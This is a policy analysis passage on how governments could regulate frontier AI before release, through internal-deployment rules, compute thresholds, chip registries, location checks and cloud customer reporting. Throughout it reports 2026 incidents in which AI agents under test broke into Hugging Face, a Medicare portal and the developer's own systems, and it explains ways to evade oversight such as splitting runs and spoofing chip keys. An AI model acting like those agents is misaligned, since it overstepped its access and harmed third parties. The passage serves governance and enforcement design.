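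A rule on internal use has practical advantages over a rule on training. Once a model is in internal use, it can be tested, as it can at release, and the developer knows which employees and systems have access to it. The rule would have covered Mythos Preview during its six weeks inside Anthropic, and it would also cover a model that a company never meant to sell.

However, the rule doesn't fit the 2026 incidents well. OpenAI describes both as happening during training or evaluation. If a model is deployed only once staff use it for their work, the model behind the Hugging Face attack may not have been deployed, and the duties would have begun too late or never. A company could also call a model "in testing" for months while its researchers used it for their work.

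The regulator could instead base the rule on what the model can access, with duties beginning, for example, the first time a developer connects it to the internet or company systems. This would probably have covered the agent that researched medical spending. It would have missed the Hugging Face agents, because OpenAI had tried to keep them offline. To cover them, the rule would have to apply to every run in which a model can execute code, however well the developer believes it has isolated the model. Developers conduct such runs during training as well as afterward, so the rule would become a training-stage requirement for much of what it covers.

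It would still do nothing about theft. Deciding when an updated model counts as a new one would also be difficult again, because Maheshwari and colleagues' phrase "substantially more capable or riskier" leaves that judgment largely to the developer unless the regulator sets a measure in advance.

Even with these gaps, a rule on internal deployment would improve on one that starts at release. It would cover the long period in which a company relies on a model that nobody else can examine, and it would require evidence that the developer should already have. As with SB 53's framework on internal risks, though, no public event would show the authority when the duty had begun.

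### Could an outsider see a violation?

Even when a model harms computers outside the company, the victim may not notice the attack or may not know who caused it. Hugging Face noticed, but OpenAI had to establish whose agents were responsible. Services Australia learned of the intrusion into its computers only from OpenAI's email.

Independent researchers have had some success identifying what agents did from the traces they leave on other people's sites. Diario TI's *Un agente de OpenAI accedió sin autorización a un portal de Medicare* reports that Transluce, a research organization, identified three more episodes from May and June in which agents probed websites for weaknesses. The targets were a digital library at the University of New Mexico, the Data USA platform and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Transluce found no evidence that any of the probes succeeded, and it could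 directly link only the last two to agents attributed to OpenAI.

These methods work only if a model interacts with something outside the company. A developer could let hundreds of employees use an untested model, or fail to file a required report on internal use, without leaving a trace in any website's logs or prompting a complaint from a victim. The same is true if an employee quietly misuses the model. To detect such violations, an authority would have to rely on the company's records, staff willing to report, or evaluators working inside the company.

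After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked two independent research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyze how its agents had behaved. They got a rare look at how an unreleased model behaved, and published 91 pages of analysis. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. The team's observations in late May, the security response of 5 July and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own research systems fell mainly or entirely outside those dates.

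The public knows about the earlier warnings because OpenAI described them in a technical report it released on the same day. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the report shows that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this. To get the same information from a less forthcoming company, an authority would need the power to choose which dates and documents to examine.

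### The incidents came out without a training rule

Opponents of training-stage requirements can fairly reply that both incidents became public although no authority was supervising the training. Hugging Face caught the intruder, OpenAI investigated and published its findings, and Australia's parliament obtained testimony and documents. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the Australian inquiry that after the Hugging Face attack his company had searched hundreds of millions of conversation records and found no similar cases on Australian sites.

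Existing law may also cover some harm that occurs before release. Breaking into a computer system is generally a crime whether the intruder's software is on sale or still in testing. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told Jose and Thomas that policymakers should first consider enforcing the laws they have against unauthorized intrusion. Enforcing them may be difficult if, as OpenAI says, its models acted in ways the company did not intend. The Australian government is considering changes to its criminal law for cases of serious misconduct, which suggests it is not confident that the present offenses are enough.

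The reply is right about one kind of rule, a duty to report large training runs. Under that duty, a government would have learned that OpenAI was training a model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, but not what the agents were doing. Requiring approval before training would have helped only if the approval set conditions on containment and monitoring and someone checked that they were met.

But the incidents are weak evidence that voluntary detection is enough, because nobody knows how many others stayed hidden. The Medicare case came to light only because the Hugging Face attack prompted a search. If the July agents had picked a victim with poorer security, OpenAI might have had no reason to look at its June records. Its own alert on 19 July might still have led it to those records, but by then the agents had been misbehaving for two months. OpenAI is now reviewing its agents' tests back to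 November 2025, so it evidently does not assume that it has found every incident.

In both cases, the company also eventually chose to disclose what happened. Albanese's government plans legislation in 2027 that would require companies to report misaligned behavior and cyber incidents. A new regulator would oversee security controls during development and deployment, test models independently and impose significant penalties. Infobae notes that the government's announcement did not specify deadlines or penalties, or define when a model is out of control. Enforcement depends heavily on that definition, because a developer with billions of runs to search has to know whether an agent that tried a locked page and gave up counts as an incident, or only one that got in.

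## Deciding which training runs a rule covers

A training-stage requirement has to apply before anyone can test the finished model. A law could require developers to report any model that will be dangerous, but *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that a model's abilities are hardest to establish while it is still in training. Such a law would also give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities. Lawmakers have mostly used compute thresholds instead, so that a rule applies to any model whose training takes more than a set number of FLOP.

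### Why lawmakers count computation

For several years, developers made models more capable mainly by training them with more computation and more data. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains why this suited regulators. Regularities known as scaling laws let researchers roughly predict a model's performance from the computation and data used to train it, so a government could guess how good a model would be before it existed. Large training runs also needed scarce chips and a lot of energy, which an authority can track, and only a few rich companies could afford such runs.

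The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add the practical reason that computation combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number, which a developer can estimate fairly easily.

Nobody has shown that danger begins at a particular amount of training compute. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Ball and Ramakrishnan found nothing in the research literature to suggest that such models are especially likely to cause a catastrophe. Most of the bill's supporters defended the threshold as a rough way to capture the generation of models after GPT-4.

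The EU presumes that a model above its threshold of 10^25 FLOP is among the most advanced, but the provider can argue otherwise. The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. The provider can't avoid the classification by pointing to its safeguards, because the Commission regards those as a way of managing the risk. The Commission can also apply the classification to a model below the threshold.

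### Two ways to estimate a run

The Commission's guidelines describe two methods. One starts from the model:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. For each token in training, a forward pass through the model produces a prediction, and a backward pass works out how to adjust the parameters. The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass takes about four, for a total of about six. A model with 2.5 billion parameters and 12 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 1.8 × 10^23 operations (FLOP). Many recent models use only some of their parameters on each token, and for those the estimator has to count only the active ones.

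The other method starts from the hardware:

training FLOP = chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Utilization is the average share of peak speed that the chips reach. One model in the Commission's examples took 370,000 H100-hours to train. At a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and 50 percent utilization, that comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

The two methods use different records, so an auditor can check one against the other. The parameter and token counts come from the developer's own files, but the chip hours may also appear in a cloud company's bills. Suppose a developer declares a model with 200 billion parameters and 7 trillion tokens. The first formula gives 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU threshold. If the bills show 6,000 H100s running for 100 days, the second formula gives about 1.8 × 10^25 at 35 percent utilization. The auditor can then ask the developer about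 the discrepancy, which may have an innocent explanation, such as utilization of only 16 percent or weeks of unrelated experiments.

The Commission accepts compute estimates that are, in the provider's best judgment, accurate to within 30 percent, so a developer that honestly reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP could have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25 and crossed the threshold without knowing it. Under the guidelines, providers should estimate the total before the large pretraining run starts and, if it falls below the threshold, keep monitoring it for the rest of the model's life.

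### From FLOP to chips and megawatts

An inspector can't see FLOP, so it helps to convert a threshold into a number of chips. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second. At 35 percent utilization, it does about 3 × 10^21 FLOP in 100 days (10^15 × 0.35 × 8.64 million seconds). A 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP therefore takes about 33,000 H100s, and a 100-day run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 3,300.

The larger run needs about 33 megawatts and the smaller one 3.3, at about one kilowatt per chip, the rate used in Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate. The higher estimate cited earlier, 1.3 kilowatts per chip, would raise both figures by almost a third.

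The results are sensitive to the assumptions. With the 50 percent utilization in the Commission's examples, 10^26 FLOP takes only about 23,000 chips. An H100 does roughly twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, and the Commission counts both kinds equally, so the same chips can cross a threshold in about half the time if the developer trains in 8-bit. Newer chips do more work for the same electricity, so a given run will gradually need a smaller building.

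The developer can also train for longer. A 10^26 FLOP run spread over a full year needs only about 9,000 H100s and 9 megawatts, which is just under the size at which satellite images reliably reveal data centers. The model would arrive nine months later, a delay that a company in a close race might not accept but a government working in secret might.

Some rules set thresholds for computing capacity as well as total computation. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and data centers capable of more than 10^20 operations a second. A data center with that capacity would need about 100,000 H100 chips and could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in 33 days at 35 percent utilization. A capacity threshold applies however slowly the owner trains, and an authority can check it by counting chips. A developer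 could still avoid it by dividing the chips among several sites or renting them through several cloud accounts.

### The main thresholds

The lowest limits in the table come from a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of AI far more capable than people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The California figure comes from Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The chip and power figures assume that training lasts 100 days at 35 percent utilization and that each chip draws one kilowatt.

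| Training FLOP | Rule | What happens above it | H100s | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | MIRI's proposed treaty | Approval and monitoring | 3 | 3 kilowatts |
| 10^23 | EU guidelines | Model usually counts as general-purpose if it generates language, images or video | 33 | 33 kilowatts |
| 10^24 | MIRI's proposed treaty | Ban | 330 | 0.33 megawatts |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | Presumption of systemic risk; notice to the Commission | 3,300 | 3.3 megawatts |
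| 10^26 | California's SB 53 | Model counts as a frontier model | 33,000 | 33 megawatts |

The thresholds serve different purposes. California uses its threshold to decide which releases need a transparency report, so a rule that applies at deployment still depends on training compute. The EU uses its threshold to decide who must notify the Commission, possibly before training begins. MIRI's proposal is meant to stop progress, so its ban has to start below the strongest existing models. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. They chose a low limit because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous, and they consider setting it too high far worse than setting it too low.

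Their treaty would also forbid anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. At 35 percent utilization, sixteen H100s would need more than five and a half years to reach the ban at 10^24 FLOP, but only three weeks to reach the approval threshold at 10^22. The chip limit therefore helps enforce the ban but does little to enforce the approval requirement, because a small group could finish a run that needs approval on chips it may legally keep in an office.

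Thresholds in other proposals differ by as much as a factor of a million. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites one treaty proposal with a threshold of 10^21 FLOP, which a single H100 could reach in about a month. Koopmanschap and Barten list two proposals that would require licenses from 10^25 FLOP and ban training only above 10^27 FLOP, which takes about 330,000 H100s for 100 days.

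### What counts toward the total

A threshold also needs a definition of training. The Commission generally says that providers should count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes pretraining, fine-tuning and usually the generation of artificial training data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it has to count the computation used to generate all 100. It need not count safety tests, exploratory research that only informed its staff, or failed experiments with artificial data whose results it discarded.

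The line between a discarded sample and a discarded experiment will be hard to police. Suppose a developer spends 9 × 10^24 FLOP on pretraining and 2 × 10^24 on generating data. If it trains on any of the data, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 and it must notify the Commission. If it describes the data as a failed experiment, the total stays below the threshold of 10^25. An enforcer can tell which is true only from the records of what went into the training run.

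Ball and Ramakrishnan list further questions. Training runs often fail and restart from a saved copy, and a law has to specify whether the repeated work counts twice. If a model keeps learning while customers use it, all the computation used to run it might count as training. American states could answer these questions differently, so the same model could be covered in one state and exempt in another. Companies near the threshold would have a reason to choose their accounting methods carefully, and regulators would have to spend scarce staff time on audits that might not make anyone safer.

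These problems matter most for runs close to the threshold. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP exceeds California's threshold under any sensible definition. An authority can reduce disputes by requiring developers to report runs from, say, half the threshold, so that the duty to report depends less on the precise total.

### Gains from post-training

A more serious weakness is that developers have found ways to improve models without a larger pretraining run. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that when governments first adopted compute thresholds, people usually assumed that pretraining took about 99 percent of the computation. By mid-2025, industry observers estimated that post-training took 10 to 20 percent and expected its share to rise.

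Ball and Ramakrishnan's main example is OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024. OpenAI trained it to reason at length before replying, using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. It did much better than other leading models, particularly in mathematics and programming. A much smaller version, o1-mini, also beat many leading models in both, though Ball and Ramakrishnan think its training almost certainly used less than 10^26 FLOP.

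Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably used less training computation than GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier. A threshold set between the two would have covered the older model but not the newer one. OpenAI doesn't publish the figures, and one pair of models doesn't show that training runs will keep getting smaller, but the estimate is good evidence that a developer's newest model need not be the one that used the most training computation.

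Caputo wrote in early 2025, when several companies had reportedly been disappointed by their latest large pretraining runs, though he noted that others disputed this. He doubted that the EU's term "cumulative" computation could cover the new methods without being stretched quite far. The Commission's guidelines, published that July, did read the term broadly and included post-training. California's law also adds the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to that of the original run. Both can therefore count post-training, but a FLOP of post-training doesn't have the same effect as a FLOP of pretraining. If a small amount of reinforcement learning improves a model greatly, the total will barely rise.

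MIRI's treaty would set a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training, a tenth of the threshold for its general ban. Sixteen H100s would take about seven months to reach that limit.

### Reusing someone else's model

A company can also start with a model that another company has trained. Under the EU's one-third rule for modified models, this can leave a model above the threshold with nobody responsible for reporting it. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2.9 × 10^24, the total is nearly 1.2 × 10^25, but the first company stayed below the 10^25 threshold and the second added less than a third of the original compute. The Commission calls the rule indicative, so it could still treat the second company as a provider, but it would first have to learn about the model.

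A cheaper method is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate the answers of a large one. Under the guidelines, the small model's total includes the computation used to generate those answers, unless the answers are public, but not the computation used to train the large model. Caparelli Piochi warns that a small model can inherit abilities from a large one through distillation and remain below the threshold. He suggests that developers disclose which models theirs came from, which would help when developers are honest.

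### Better algorithms and more thinking time

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. Scher and colleagues expect models trained at their 10^24 FLOP limit when the treaty takes effect to be more capable, perhaps much more capable, than models trained at that scale today. If the computation needed for a dangerous ability halved every year, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP now would take 10^25 in a little over three years, and the site needed to produce it would shrink from 33 megawatts to 3.3.

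As computation gets cheaper, more ordinary models exceed a fixed computation threshold. Critics of SB 1047 raised this objection, and its sponsors responded by limiting the bill to models whose computation also cost at least $100 million. The same threshold can end up missing a dangerous model from an efficient developer while covering harmless models from ordinary companies.

Training compute is an even weaker measure when models reason longer at the time of use. According to Caparelli Piochi, DeepSeek-R1 matched o1's reported performance after about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP of training, roughly a third of the EU threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that dozens or hundreds of small models working together might be as dangerous as one large model, and a rule based on each model's training compute would cover none of them.

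Regulators can lower the threshold. The Commission, for example, can change the EU threshold and add other measures, such as benchmark scores. But a lower threshold covers more developers, many of them harmless, and Koopmanschap and Barten argue that hidden sites become much harder to find as the necessary equipment shrinks. The same threshold can therefore be too high to cover the dangerous models and too low to enforce against a developer who hides.

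A large training run is a good reason to look closely at a developer. A run above 10^26 FLOP still requires a lot of money and equipment, and whoever pays for it presumably expects a strong model. However, a small run is not good evidence that a model is safe.

### Covering companies instead of models

In a July 2025 paper published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ball and Ramakrishnan propose rules that target companies. Their sample wording would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is illustrative. They count five to ten companies at the frontier in the United States.

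Their main argument is that companies change more slowly than models. Legislators can track spending even if they can't keep up with the latest training methods. The law also wouldn't have to define what counts as a new model, because a covered company would report regularly on whatever it was training, storing or using, and report major decisions in between. This would have suited the OpenAI incidents of 2026 better than a rule about releases, because the duties would have covered an internal research model whether or not it counted as deployed.

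A company-based rule can also address risks that regulators can't identify from a model's size, such as a thief stealing an algorithm or an employee sabotaging security systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. Regulators can approve a drug as a product because it stays the same after it leaves the factory, but they supervise banks because a bank's failures can make a safe financial product risky overnight.

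To avoid the rule, a company might split itself into several firms that each spend less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat commonly controlled companies as one, and that the split would be obvious with so few developers at the frontier. Their reply is convincing for well-known American companies, but less so for a group that has owners in several countries and accounts the authority can't read.

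They take more seriously the objection that their rule would miss dangerous models made by developers behind the frontier, and admit they have no very good answer. The gap could be large. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, the 3,300 chips needed for a 10^25 run cost about $100 million, so a developer could buy them, cross the EU threshold three times in a year and still spend far less than $1 billion. Even the 33,000 chips needed for a 10^26 run cost only about $1 billion, and renting them for 100 days would cost much less.

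SB 53 uses both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and its heavier duties fall on "large" developers, which PolicyRisk, a bill-tracking site, describes as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Revenue is easy to check, but a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell could train a very large model and still not count as a large developer. Spending would be a better test for such a company.

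The safest design for an authority that wants to cover training is probably to apply the rule to any developer that meets either a spending test or a compute test. The spending test would keep the leading companies covered when their models get smaller, and the compute test would cover a newcomer that makes one very large run. Neither test would identify a developer that nobody knows about, because such a developer would file neither accounts nor a compute estimate. Still, a compute threshold gives cloud providers something they can report, because they can see that a customer has rented 33,000 chips for 100 days but not how much it spends on research in total.

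## Tracking chips and cloud customers

A very large training run requires thousands of specialized chips, and buying them or renting them from a cloud company leaves records with other businesses. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking the chips rather than trying to find secret data centers, because few companies make the chips and data centers can be hard to recognize. Distributed training, in which separate groups of chips train one model over ordinary networks, may also let several smaller sites replace one large site.

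### Why an authority can count chips

Only a few companies can do the hardest steps in making an AI chip. As Koopmanschap and Barten explain, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic, the part of the chip that does the arithmetic. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory that supplies the logic with data. TSMC also does far more than any other company of the advanced packaging that joins logic and memory into one unit.

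An authority can therefore count chips in a few places and check one company's figures against another's. Suppose a chip design uses eight stacks of memory. If the memory makers report delivering 8 million stacks for it and the packaging plant reports 900,000 finished chips, 800,000 stacks are missing. They may be spoiled, in storage, or inside 100,000 unreported chips. To hide those chips, the packaging plant would need its suppliers to falsify their figures too.

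Koopmanschap and Barten think that tracking every new chip from the factory would be enough, for now, to control new ones. They don't believe anyone could currently build a secret factory for the most advanced chips, because it would be too large and complex. That could change if dangerous models come to need fewer or simpler chips. Their analysis covers only what is technically possible. In practice, the authority would need help from governments where these companies operate. Chinese companies also make some AI chips in China, and outsiders can't count those without China's cooperation.

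### What a registry records

A chip registry records who holds each AI chip and where, and is updated at every transfer. Each finished chip needs a serial number, and each company that handles the chip has to report when it receives it and when it passes it on. The table shows what a registry could record as a chip moves from the factory to a data center and beyond.

| Stage | New entry | What the authority can compare it with |
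|---|---|---|
| Manufacture and testing | Number of working logic parts | Silicon wafers used and the normal failure rate |
| Packaging | Serial number of each finished chip | Deliveries of memory |
| Server assembly | Which chips are in which server | The chip designer's sales records |
| Sale or export | Buyer, buyer's owner, destination and date | Export licenses and shipping records |
| Installation | Operator and address | An inspection or a remote location check |
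| Resale, repair or disposal | New holder, or proof of destruction | The buyer's report or the returned parts |

When both sides of a transfer report it, the authority can detect missing chips. If a server maker reports shipping 1,000 chips to a data center and the data center confirms 940, the authority knows the serial numbers of the missing 60 and who last held them. Without the registry, it might learn only that a data center had fewer chips than its owner bought.

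A registry also has to include the millions of chips that companies sold before it existed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests starting with declarations and physical inspections, then keeping the chips under monitoring. Epoch AI used public sources to match about 78 percent of the world's advanced AI chips to an owner, and a government that can demand sales records should be able to trace more. But a company can own chips in dozens of buildings, so inspectors need to know the chips' locations as well as their owners.

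### Chips smuggled to China

US law restricts sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, so smugglers can make a lot of money by diverting them. In March 2026, prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* reports that the Justice Department charged three people that month with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of AI chips to China, probably in the same case.

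Scher and colleagues put the price of an H100 at about $31,000 in 2025, so $2.5 billion would buy about 80,000 of them. That is more than twice the number needed to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. The number of chips would be smaller if the sum includes the servers around them, and the charges are still allegations. The total is also unknown, because one prosecution covers only what investigators found.

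The 1.12 million chips that Epoch AI attributes to China are not an estimate of smuggling either, because Nvidia has sold some less advanced chips there legally. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports $2.4 billion of such sales in the three months to October 2026.

Smugglers can also send chips through a third country where the sale is legal. A US rule of November 2026 therefore requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the US government considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Receiving countries can help by keeping their own records. Malaysia's trade minister said that month that data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

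### Checking a chip's location by signal delay

An inspector can confirm that a chip is where the registry places it, but visits are expensive and a chip can move the next day. A remote check uses the fact that signals take time to travel. In optical fiber they cover about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a trusted server sends a message to a chip and times the reply, the farthest the chip can be is:

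maximum distance = reply time × signal speed ÷ 2

The division by two accounts for the signal traveling both ways. If the server is in Singapore and the reply arrives after 1 millisecond, the signal traveled at most 200 kilometers in total, so the chip is within about 100 kilometers of the server. This area includes parts of Malaysia and Indonesia, so the check can't determine which country the chip is in, but it does rule out China. A reply from the Chinese island of Hainan, almost 2,000 kilometers away, would take at least about 20 milliseconds.

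The result is only an upper limit on the chip's distance. Cables rarely run in a straight line and network equipment adds delay, so a chip 30 kilometers away might take 3 milliseconds to reply. The server could then conclude only that the chip is within 300 kilometers. A slow reply is therefore poor evidence of smuggling. The server can repeat the test and keep the fastest reply, and tests from servers in several cities narrow the location to the area within every server's limit. An authority that can't be sure the whole connection runs over fiber should allow for radio links, which are about one and a half times as fast. A 1-millisecond reply then places the chip within 150 kilometers instead of 100.

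The server also has to verify that the reply came from the right chip. It can send a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored inside it. The registry holds a matching public key for each serial number, so the server can check the signature but can't produce one itself. If someone extracted the secret key, however, another device could answer in the chip's place from an approved location. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this the main security issue and says that chips will probably need better protection against tampering. Until they have it, inspectors can make occasional unannounced visits to compare the serial numbers in the racks with the registry.

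A chip that is switched off or disconnected can't reply, so the rule has to require the owner to explain a missing reply. Otherwise, a smuggler could avoid the check by disconnecting the chip from the internet.

### How well tracking works now

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States must use its free Fleet Intelligence tool (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips. The tool uses server data and signal delay to assess whether chips are at authorized locations (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). It covers more than 100,000 chips, about half a percent of the 20.2 million in Epoch AI's count.

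Tecnoandroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that a data center using Fleet Intelligence installs a program on its servers that sends readings to a cloud service run by Nvidia. The tool works with three generations of chips, Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but it can use a secret key to confirm a chip's identity only on the newer two. It therefore lacks this protection for the H100, a very common AI chip from the Hopper generation.

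Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts or exactly how audits will establish location. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometers) at best. That is usually precise enough to identify the country but not the building. The tool also relies on Nvidia, which profits from selling the chips, to do the checking, although the company says it will keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery.

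The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require some kind of check on exported chips. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't comment. The company's announcement two weeks later makes his account more believable, at least for checks that use software on existing chips.

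The bill passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee by 42 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defense bill, though The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Trump administration had not endorsed it. On 3 December the sponsors got the last lawmaker's approval they needed to put it in the final defense bill. Eastland reports that both chambers still had to pass the defense bill, as they have every year for half a century.

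The requirement could be met without tracking chips remotely. *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (House Rules Committee, July 2025) lets the Commerce Department accept on-site audits, certifications by American companies that control the chips, remote location checks or other methods. Under the version that the House committee passed, the department must, within a year, require one of these methods and write a rule that makes companies report any sign of tampering and any chip whose location they can't confirm.

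Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, objects in the essay *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the audits need only be "periodic". If a data center knows when inspectors are coming, it can borrow or move chips beforehand. Rehman also notes that the department is allowed but not required to record the location and end user of every exported chip. Without that record, the department could collect thousands of reports and still not know how many chips were missing.

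Even with a mandatory record, the bill would cover only chips outside the United States, and its purpose is to stop chips from reaching countries such as China. An American developer could train an unreported model on domestic chips without violating the bill. A registry for enforcing training rules would have to include those chips.

### What cloud companies know about their customers

A registry shows that a cloud company holds 50,000 chips in Malaysia, for example, but not who is renting them. To find out, the authority has to rely on know-your-customer checks like those in banking. A cloud provider must identify its customers and report certain uses to the authority.

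*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) lists what cloud providers can record. A provider knows the customer's name, billing address, payment details and internet addresses. It also knows how many chips the customer reserved, of what type and for how long, because it has to set them aside. To keep its equipment running, it measures how much data moves between servers, how much enters and leaves the data center, and how much electricity the servers use. Some providers also record how busy each chip and its memory are.

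Cloud providers don't normally see a customer's code, training data or model, because collecting these would breach the customer's privacy. They can tell from their records how large a job was and how constantly the chips exchanged data, but not what the model can do.

Data center operators know less when a company places its own servers in their building and pays for space, power and cooling. An advisory on Mondaq (2026) warns that operators who merely host servers may have assumed that US export controls were not their concern. It recommends that they find out which chips are in the building, who owns and uses them, and for what. A developer with its own data center has no provider, so the authority has to find its chips through the registry.

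### The US rule on remote access

Until November 2026, US export rules covered shipping a chip to a Chinese company but generally didn't cover renting the company time on the same chip in another country. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the Commerce Department's earlier advice that a provider of computing capacity doesn't ship anything to the user. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls for the department, changed this with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November.

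Under the rule, a supplier needs a license if it knows that a data center anywhere will provide computing capacity with a total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another restricted country. A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 does 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800 and the limit is equal to about 760 H100s.

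A cluster of 760 H100s has far fewer chips than a leading developer uses. At 35 percent utilization, it would take more than 14 months to complete a run of 10^25 FLOP and about 12 years to complete one of 10^26. A low limit makes it harder to assemble a large run from several small rentals. The rule also adds together the capacity of linked data centers that share work.

National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that the bureau expects a chip supplier to get records of the data center's checks on its customers, including whether restricted companies directly or indirectly own or control them. The rule can also apply to chips that a data center already has, if it later starts renting them to such a company. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), if a data center refuses to provide the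 information, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. The bureau then doesn't have to prove what the supplier knew, which would be difficult when everyone involved has a reason not to ask.

As with the June order against Anthropic, the legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale points out that the bureau had supported a bill that would give it power over remote access, so the rule could face a challenge in court.

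The rule also applies only to certain customers, so a French or American company could rent 33,000 chips to train a dangerous model and no one would have to report it under the rule. But the checks it requires would help enforce a training-stage requirement, since a provider that already verifies who owns its customers could also report which of them rent enough chips for a covered run.

### Detecting a run that someone has split up

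A reporting threshold gives developers a reason to split a large training run into parts that each fall below it. In banking, splitting a large payment to avoid a report is called structuring. Seferis and Fist examine three forms of structuring in computing: running the parts one after another, running them at the same time in different places, and disguising training as other work.

Their method has two stages. Each provider first compares a job with limits on its total computation, its speed in operations per second, and the rate at which its servers exchange data. A job that exceeds all three limits counts as training, and one that exceeds only some counts as potential training. They suggest setting the computation limit at about 10^24 FLOP for a law with a threshold of 10^26, so that the provider notices a job that is only a hundredth of the whole training run.

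In the second stage, someone adds up the customer's flagged jobs. The total includes jobs that follow one another, and jobs that run at the same time if they exchange a lot of data, since the parts of a shared training run normally have to keep updating each other. If the total computation or speed is too high, an inspector takes a closer look. For example, ten successive jobs of 10^25 FLOP would each be flagged and together reach the legal threshold.

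Seferis and Fist would set the speed limit so low that a developer who stayed under it to evade the system would need three or four years to train a frontier model, by which time other developers would have moved on to newer models. A run of 10^26 FLOP over three years needs an average of about 10^18 operations a second, which is about what 3,000 H100s deliver at 35 percent utilization. They argue that disguising the work doesn't help much, because a developer can add fake activity but can't remove the computation that training needs.

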